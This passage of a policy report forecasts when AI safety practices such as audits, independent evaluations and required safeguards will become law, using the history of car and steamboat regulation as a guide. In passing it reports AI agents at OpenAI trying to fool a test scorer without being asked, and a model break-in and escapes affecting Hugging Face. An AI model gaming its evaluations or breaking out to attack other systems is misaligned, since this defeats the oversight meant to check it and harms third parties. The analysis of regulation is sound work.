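| July 24 | Massachusetts Senate approves independent evaluations | Unclear; the vote came three days after OpenAI's announcement |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models still in training | A direct response |
| September 4 | State legislators call for an industry safety pact | They cite it |
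| September 16 | Advocacy groups ask the Senate for binding standards | They cite the summer's incidents |
| November 18 | California officials recommend mandatory safety standards | They cite dozens of escapes and attacks |

The first political reaction came within days, when Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded mandatory testing and disclosure of security incidents, as Fortune (2026) reports. Legislators from California, New York and Illinois proposed the pact in September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In their letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups argue that voluntary transparency isn't enough and that the government should set the standards.

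California's November recommendations are the most demanding. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom has recently signed SB 813, on independent bodies that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the break-in can't have prompted them, though it may have made them easier to sign.

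So far the incident has changed what people ask for more than what the law requires. The scandal over General Motors and Nader also broke when Congress was already considering action, and Congress passed the safety act later that year. For a similar result here, legislators would have to turn the November recommendations into a bill.

### Where the companies stand

Carmakers usually fought safety rules together, through a trade association. AI companies have divided, sometimes over the same bill.

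New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The rewrite was largely meant to match California's wording, according to CalMatters (2025). Matching it also helped companies, because California's law did not require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech lobbying had weakened California's law too.

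Illinois kept its audit clause, and only five legislators voted against the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them and that the audit only checks whether a company keeps its own promises. This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, but the trade groups still have a point about quality because, as NYU Stern acknowledges, vague promises are hard to audit.

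Both supporters had something to gain. They already published frameworks, so the law would raise their costs less than those of a developer without one, and it would hold their competitors to similar duties. Anthropic had promised outside reviews of its own policy in 2024. The trade groups represent a wider range of technology companies, for which a precedent on mandatory audits could be costly.

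The two supporters, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about the Massachusetts proposal, which would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days but would not let the state use the results to halt development. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers a uniform standard based on the Illinois law and warns that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal.

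Fowler's comparison fairly describes the difference in burden, but inspecting the brake lights wouldn't reveal a dangerous engine. His point about delay depends on details such as whether a company must wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. OpenAI also has an obvious commercial reason to avoid slower releases. Anthropic benefits from being known as the careful company, and strict testing would burden it less than competitors that now test less. The dispute may not matter if the provision fails. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the bill that has no frontier AI rules.

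OpenAI's position has shifted. It opposed California's 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. After the break-in, it asked the state to make developers monitor models in training for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an escape that damaged only the developer's own systems. Critics quoted in the article suspect the request is self-serving, since OpenAI can advertise how powerful its unreleased models are while taking credit for restraint. Legislators can nonetheless cite the request as an admission that a model can be dangerous before its release.

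These divisions make AI rules easier to pass than car rules were, because when a trade group calls a requirement impractical, legislators can point to a leading developer that supports it. No large American carmaker supported the requirement during the airbag fight, although General Motors stayed out of the 1972 lawsuit. But the two AI companies agreed on a rule close to existing practice and disagreed about one that went well beyond it. Carmakers made a similar distinction when they accepted the stability control rule and sued over the automatic braking rule.

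### An insurance institute for AI

IIHS tests car safety in the United States independently of carmakers and the government. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes an equivalent for AI that would keep devising new tests, hire leading experts, and publish results that ordinary people could understand. Such a body needs no power to ban anything. Frazier points out that early crash-injury research led carmakers to adopt safer door latches without a legal requirement.

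He suggests three ways to pay for it: contributions from AI insurers, a trust funded by the largest developers, or a public source outside the normal budget process. A trust would be the quickest to create, but the companies being tested would supply the money. Public funding would probably need an act of Congress, which has been deadlocked on AI.

Insurers would be the best sponsors of research into preventing AI losses if they carried enough of the risk. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they save money when cars become safer, and they supported airbags for years over carmakers' opposition. With AI, many insurers currently have the easier option of not covering the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes a loss has little reason to fund research into preventing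 it.

To do for AI what they did for cars, insurers would have to cover AI losses routinely and record which model and safeguards each customer used. If they pooled those records, as the Highway Loss Data Institute does for cars, researchers could compare the number of claims with the amount of insured use. Public databases lack the usage data needed to calculate such rates. Insurers could also charge less for products that did well in tests, giving business customers a reason to ask about the results. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would speed this up, much as state laws made car insurance nearly universal.

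This would work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent that leaks a customer's files. A catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer as well as a developer, and insurers have no past claims to use in setting a price.

The tests would also be harder to protect. After IIHS introduced a frontal crash test on the driver's side in 2012, some makers strengthened only that side of the car. AI developers could also train a model to do well on a published test. The agents at OpenAI tried to fool the scorer without anyone asking them to. An AI institute would have to keep many of its tasks secret and replace them often. It could buy access to public models, just as IIHS buys cars from dealers, but it would need the developer's permission or a law to test an unreleased model.

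## Forecasts for AI evaluations and safeguards

Three of the six AI practices are already law in at least one American state, but none of the three requires developers to let outsiders test a model. The history of car safety features can help estimate when the more demanding practices might become law, and when any of the six might become federal law.

### Three questions and a rate

The method starts with three questions about a practice:

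1. How many of the developers a law would cover already do it?
2. Would their current practice satisfy the legal text?
3. Has a legislature ordered it?

All three answers were favorable for stability control, and the rule came quickly. The second answer was no for automatic braking, because hardly any cars could pass the test. Regulators still issued a rule because Congress had ordered one, and carmakers then fought it. The table applies the same questions to the AI practices.

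| Practice | Who already does it | Would that satisfy a law? | Has a legislature ordered it? | Years from first use to first state signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 12 of 20 companies that had promised to, by March 2025 | Mostly, since each company writes its own | California, 2025 | 2.0 |
| Reporting incidents | No clear practice before the law | Unknown | California, 2025 | – |
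| Third-party audit | One company had promised it before Illinois acted; six more promises followed | Perhaps, since the September accord leaves the auditors' task vague | Illinois, 2026 | 1.8 |
| Independent evaluation before release | Several companies, for some models | Partly, since companies choose the testers and terms | Only the Massachusetts Senate | More than 3.7 |
| Government access before release | Four of the six accord signatories | Probably, if the law asks only for access | No | More than 2 |
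| Required technical safeguards | Nearly all, in some form | Nobody can say without an agreed test | No | More than 4 |

The count for government access comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI bills, laws and codes by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It lists testing agreements between the Commerce Department's AI center and five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such counts are a poor measure of quality. CSIS also cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism, and a rating of safety frameworks in which the best company scored 34%.

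The two AI practices that have become law did so much faster than car features. The median time from first sale to final federal rule was 11 years for car features, and the lap belt's first state law took 5 years. But averaging only the AI practices that became law leaves out those that haven't, which is the same mistake as ignoring car features that no rule ever required. A fairer measure divides the number of mandates by the total years that all the practices have gone without one, including practices that still aren't required.

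For cars, the nine features with a federal rule waited 119 years in total. Pretensioners, load limiters, car antilock brakes and daytime running lights add about 148 years without a rule. Nine rules in 267 years is a rate of 3.4% a year. For AI, leaving out incident reporting because it has no clear starting date, there have been two mandates in about 13.5 years of waiting, or 15% a year. At a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of a mandate within *t* years is

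P = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

At the AI rate, a practice that is not yet law has a 15% chance of becoming law in some state by the end of 2027, 26% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2030. At the car rate, the chance by the end of 2030 is 13%.

These figures are only starting points. The car figure counts federal rules, while the AI figure counts state laws, which are easier to pass. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, since they are statistically compatible with anything from about 2% to 54% a year.

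### Adjusting for the differences

AI developers can comply with a new duty much sooner than carmakers could. This brings forward the date a law takes effect more than the date a governor signs it.

Public estimates put only three models above the state laws' computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to CSIS. The true number is probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they use. Even so, when a law covers only a handful of companies, a single company can change a bill's prospects by changing its position.

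NHTSA can set car safety standards under a 1966 law. No federal agency has a similar power over frontier models. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who aren't U.S. citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, but a general safety duty would still need an act of Congress. The state rate therefore can't be used to forecast federal law.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it still in committee. The bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders against a developer that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block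 unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act will die when this Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that Democratic control could bring a federal standard. But President Trump opposed federal legislation in September and can veto bills until January 2029. A reasonable guess is a 40% chance that both chambers pass a frontier safety law by the end of 2028 and a 65% chance that the president then signs it, which gives a 26% chance of enactment. The same reasoning gives about 15% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030, almost two years into the next presidency.

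The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal law would therefore make further state laws less likely.

A test of how well a model resists attack may soon be outdated, so legislators have a good reason not to set a passing score in a statute. This reduces the forecast likelihood of required technical safeguards more than any other factor does.

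**A severe incident.** In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked forecasters and AI experts about US limits on the computing power used to train AI. Their median forecast for such limits by 2025 was 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with a baseline of 10%. Only five or six people answered each question on average, but the threefold ratio is still useful. Suppose a severe incident has a 25% chance by the end of 2028 and would triple the chance of a federal law. The 26% forecast for a law then splits into 17% without an incident and 52% with one.

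### What would count

For these forecasts, a law counts if it binds developers of general-purpose models that exceed a computing threshold or have capabilities similar to those that do. A binding regulation also counts if a statute authorizes it. Laws that apply only to companion chatbots or government purchases don't count. Executive orders, pledges and voluntary codes don't count either.

| Practice | The law must oblige a developer to |
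|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Write a framework for severe risks and publish it, at least in redacted form |
| Reporting incidents | Tell a public authority about defined safety incidents within a fixed time |
| Third-party audit | Have an outside body check its compliance with the law or its own framework |
| Independent evaluation, any time | Have an outside body test the model itself for severe risks |
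| Independent evaluation before release | Have that test completed before the public can use the model |
| Government access before release | Let a public agency examine the model before the public can use it |
| Required technical safeguards | Install a named protective measure or reach a stated level of protection |

The table has two rows for independent evaluation because the Massachusetts proposal would require at least one evaluation every 120 days. Such a law would meet the stricter criterion only if developers had to finish an evaluation before release.

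A law counts as **signed** when a president or governor signs it, lets it become law without a signature, or has a veto overridden. An EU law counts as signed when it is published in the EU's Official Journal. A law is **in force** once developers must comply and no court has suspended the requirement. It is **enforced** when an authority goes beyond opening an investigation and obtains a penalty, a settlement or a court order under that law.

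### Forecasts for signed laws

The probabilities in the next table are this report's own estimates. Each cell gives the chances that a law is signed by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, in that order.

| Practice | At least one US state | US federal law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Signed in 2025 | 15%, 26%, 50% | 3%, 8%, 20% |
| Reporting incidents | Signed in 2025 | 15%, 26%, 50% | Adopted in 2024 |
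| Third-party audit | Signed in 2026 | 11%, 20%, 38% | 2%, 6%, 15% |
| Independent evaluation, any time | 45%, 60%, 75% | 8%, 13%, 25% | 3%, 8%, 20% |
| Independent evaluation before release | 25%, 40%, 60% | 5%, 9%, 17% | 2%, 6%, 15% |
| Government access before release | 7%, 15%, 25% | 8%, 13%, 25% | 2%, 4%, 10% |
| Required technical safeguards | 8%, 18%, 30% | 3%, 5%, 10% | 3%, 8%, 20% |

The federal column assumes that Congress will pass one broad law or none. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, much as state laws and bills do. Nearly any federal law would therefore include the first two practices. The table gives audits a three-quarters chance of being included in such a law, independent evaluation and government access half each, evaluation before release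 a third, and technical safeguards a fifth. These requirements would mostly become law together, so multiplying their federal probabilities would be a mistake.

The EU figures are low because the AI Act lets developers test their own models and choose their own protections, and only developers who sign the voluntary code are expected to have a written framework and use outside evaluators. Making these measures mandatory would probably require amending the Act.

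Government access depends on federal expertise, since states have no classified knowledge of weapons to test against. CSIS reports that Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and that the White House briefly considered mandatory review of such models. An alarming model can thus put mandatory review on the agenda within weeks, but the administration preferred to make review voluntary, as it did in the June order.

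### One estimate worked through

The 45% forecast that some state will require independent evaluation by the end of 2027 depends mainly on Massachusetts and California. In Massachusetts, negotiators may still drop the Senate's provision, but senators could then try again in the next session. The chance of a law there by the deadline is perhaps 25%. In November, California officials recommended independent testing, but Governor Newsom leaves office in January and his successor will decide whether to sign any bill. The chance of a law in California is also about 25%.

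If the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one law would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%

They aren't independent. A new incident would help both bills, while a federal law overriding state rules would probably end both. Company lobbyists will also make the same arguments in Boston and Sacramento. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a favorable year, in which each state has a 55% chance of acting, and that each has a 15% chance otherwise. The average for each state is still 25%, but the calculation becomes:

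1. In a favorable year, at least one state acts with probability 1 − 0.45 × 0.45 = 80%.
2. In any other year, the figure is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 28%.
3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 28% = 41%.

The correction is small, but if both states always did the same thing, the probability would be only 25%. Allowing a 7% chance that some other state acts when these two don't brings the total to 45%. Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted versions of an independent verification model, so interest extends beyond these two states.

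The starting rate alone would have given 15%. The forecast is higher because a bill has already passed one chamber and has the support of a leading developer.

### In force and enforced

A signature is the easiest of the three stages to forecast. The next table covers the other two.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit duty takes effect | 1% | 80% | 85% |
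| An independent evaluation duty takes effect in some state | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| A federal frontier safety law takes effect | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| California, New York or Illinois enforces its frontier law | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Illinois enforces its audit duty | Under 1% | 3% | 20% |
| The EU enforces its duties on general-purpose models | 15% | 35% | 65% |

The Illinois audit duty has about an 80% chance of beginning on schedule on January 1, 2028. This estimate assumes a 12% chance that Congress overrides the duty first and an 8% chance that the legislature or a court delays it (0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 0.81).

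Enforcement could lag for years. The fines in the three state laws are small, and California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. An attorney general who can get more under an old statute has little reason to test a new one. The EU figure is higher because the Commission can impose much larger fines and an order to restrict a model would also count.

### Comparison with published forecasts

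The largest published forecast, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, stood at 21% in July 2026 with 820 forecasters. The question covers only 2026. A copy on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, stood at 26% in May. Its definition of a safety requirement includes mandated risk assessments, evaluations and incident reporting, and an executive order would count. On Polymarket, where traders use real money, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* stood at 28%, also in May. With under four weeks of the year left and no bill near a vote, all three forecasts now look too high, though the executive order that forecasters expected in spring could have turned out to be binding.

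A longer-term Metaculus question asks whether a federal law, regulation or order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast fell from 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025) to 25% that November (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). This report's estimate of 26% for a frontier law by the end of 2028 is close to the later figure, but it is somewhat more optimistic because it covers only statutes, while the Metaculus question also counts regulations and executive orders. The July break-in and the November elections, which those forecasters could not have foreseen, justify some of the difference.

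In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10% chance of such a veto before 2028. The forecast for mandatory government access by the end of 2027 is lower, at 8%, even though access is a milder requirement than a veto. Either the older forecast was too high or the newer one is too low. The June 2026 decision to keep pre-release testing voluntary supports the lower figure.

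Other markets give much higher odds. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025* lists related questions that give an 83% chance of incident reporting requirements by 2028 and 82% for testing requirements. The testing question also requires independent audits, which should make it harder to satisfy than the incident reporting question, yet the two prices are almost equal. Very few people had traded on the testing question.

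Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* shows how unreliable such thin markets can be. It gives a 69% chance that a national safety law will be in force before 2029 and a 66% chance before 2030. These can't both be right, because any law in force before 2029 also meets the 2030 deadline.

The preemption forecast is also out of date. Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* stood at 24% in March 2026, and this Congress now has only a month left to pass legislation.

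Precise criteria may soon allow better comparisons of forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Whether a state will require independent evaluations by 2028 is an ordinary question, but much of the uncertainty in these forecasts is about conditional ones, such as how much a severe incident would raise the chance of that requirement.

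### Testing the method on earlier bills

A forecaster using this method in early 2025 would probably have expected a law like SB 53, and might reasonably have put the chance at 70%. Twelve companies had already published frameworks, and a law that let each company write its own would require little more of them. No legislature had required such frameworks, but California's had passed a stricter bill the year before.

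Outside audits would have looked much less likely, because only Anthropic had promised outside reviews of its policy. The method would have given an audit clause about a 20% chance in each state, including Illinois, where one became law. California legislators added an audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, according to CSIS.

| Clause | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
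| Published framework, SB 53 | 70% | Became law |
| Outside audit, SB 53 | 20% | Legislators removed it |
| Outside audit, RAISE Act | 20% | Legislators removed it |
| Outside audit, Illinois SB 315 | 20% | Became law |
| Ability to shut a model down, SB 1047 | 10% | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Ban on deploying high-risk models, RAISE Act | 10% | Legislators removed it |

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting a clause that became law as 1 and one that failed as 0. A perfect score is 0. These six estimates score 0.14, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.22 for always answering 33%, the share of these clauses that became law. This is weak evidence for the method, because anyone setting the estimates now already knows the outcomes. It is also weak because the cases influenced one another.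 CSIS suggests that SB 53's final text had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed.

The Illinois result is the one the method clearly got wrong. The method covered what developers were doing but not what they were willing to support. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributes part of the bill's success to a key voice's "sudden change of heart" in its favor, and reports that OpenAI endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard. The long delay before audits begin may also have made the clause easier to accept. The forecasts above therefore give extra weight to support from a leading developer. This is partly why independent evaluation, which Anthropic backs, ranks so far above technical safeguards.

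### Steam boilers

Steamboats are a test case from outside the car industry. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* began running on the Hudson in 1807, and boiler explosions soon became common as owners competed on speed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year, 31 years after the *Clermont* began running.

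The 1838 law required inspections but barely defined them. Inspectors had to certify that a hull was sound and a boiler safe, but the law stated no required level of safety. Boats also had to carry "suitable" lifesaving equipment. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in building steamboats. Many people who understood boilers had such an interest, so qualified inspectors were scarce and standards varied from place to place.

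Illinois may face the same problem in 2028, when its independent auditors will have few settled standards to apply.

A more specific law in 1852 listed permitted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and introduced licenses for pilots and engineers. Local officials still carried out the inspections. In 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the overloaded *Sultana*, killing an estimated 1,700 or more people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

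The order of these steps fits the method well. A loose duty to inspect came first, a measurable test came 14 years later, and consistent national enforcement took another 19 years. With a similar gap in AI, safeguards with a pass mark would not be required until well after 2030, so the table lists only a 30% chance of such a requirement in state law by 2030 and a 10% chance in federal law.

The method would have been bad at predicting when the 1852 law would pass. Congress passed it 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people on the Hudson, and nobody could have predicted that month from the number of owners who already tested their boilers. Disasters also did not guarantee good laws, since the first one led to rules too vague to work.

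### Objections to the comparison

**The sample is small and comes from one country and one regulator, which is a serious weakness.** Steamboats add another industry and regulator, but not another country. Halving the AI starting rate would cut the forecast chance that a waiting practice becomes state law by 2030 from 45% to 26%, and doubling the rate would raise it to 70%.

The EU adopted similar AI duties under a different legal system, but CSIS found that the European and American rules developed together, with many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups involved in both. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence of how legislatures behave in general than it would be if Europe and the United States had worked separately. The order of the forecasts, with audits ahead of outside tests and outside tests ahead of technical standards, deserves more confidence than any single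 percentage.

**Car features were proven before the law required them.** Arbel argues that AI still has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and that legislators wouldn't yet know what to require even if they wanted to act. This is a strong argument about technical safeguards, and the low forecasts for them reflect it. It is weaker for the other practices. A published framework or an incident report can be useful without stopping an attack, because its purpose is to inform the public and legislators.

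The objection also relies on an oversimplified history, since five of the nine car rules came before good crash data. However, engineers at least understood how a seat belt physically worked.

**Legislators should wait for results.** In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." They point to more than 278,000 road deaths between 2018 and 2024, after Congress failed to pass bills that would have sped up the adoption of self-driving cars. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they don't estimate how many would have been prevented. Their general point is fair, since a rule that delays a safer technology can lead to deaths.

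But that argument is about what legislators should do. California, New York and Illinois have already acted without measured results, so the lack of results may not stop other states. Frazier and Thierer's proposed remedy matters more to the forecasts. They want Congress to bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. If Congress did that without creating federal duties, most of the probabilities in the state column would fall close to zero.
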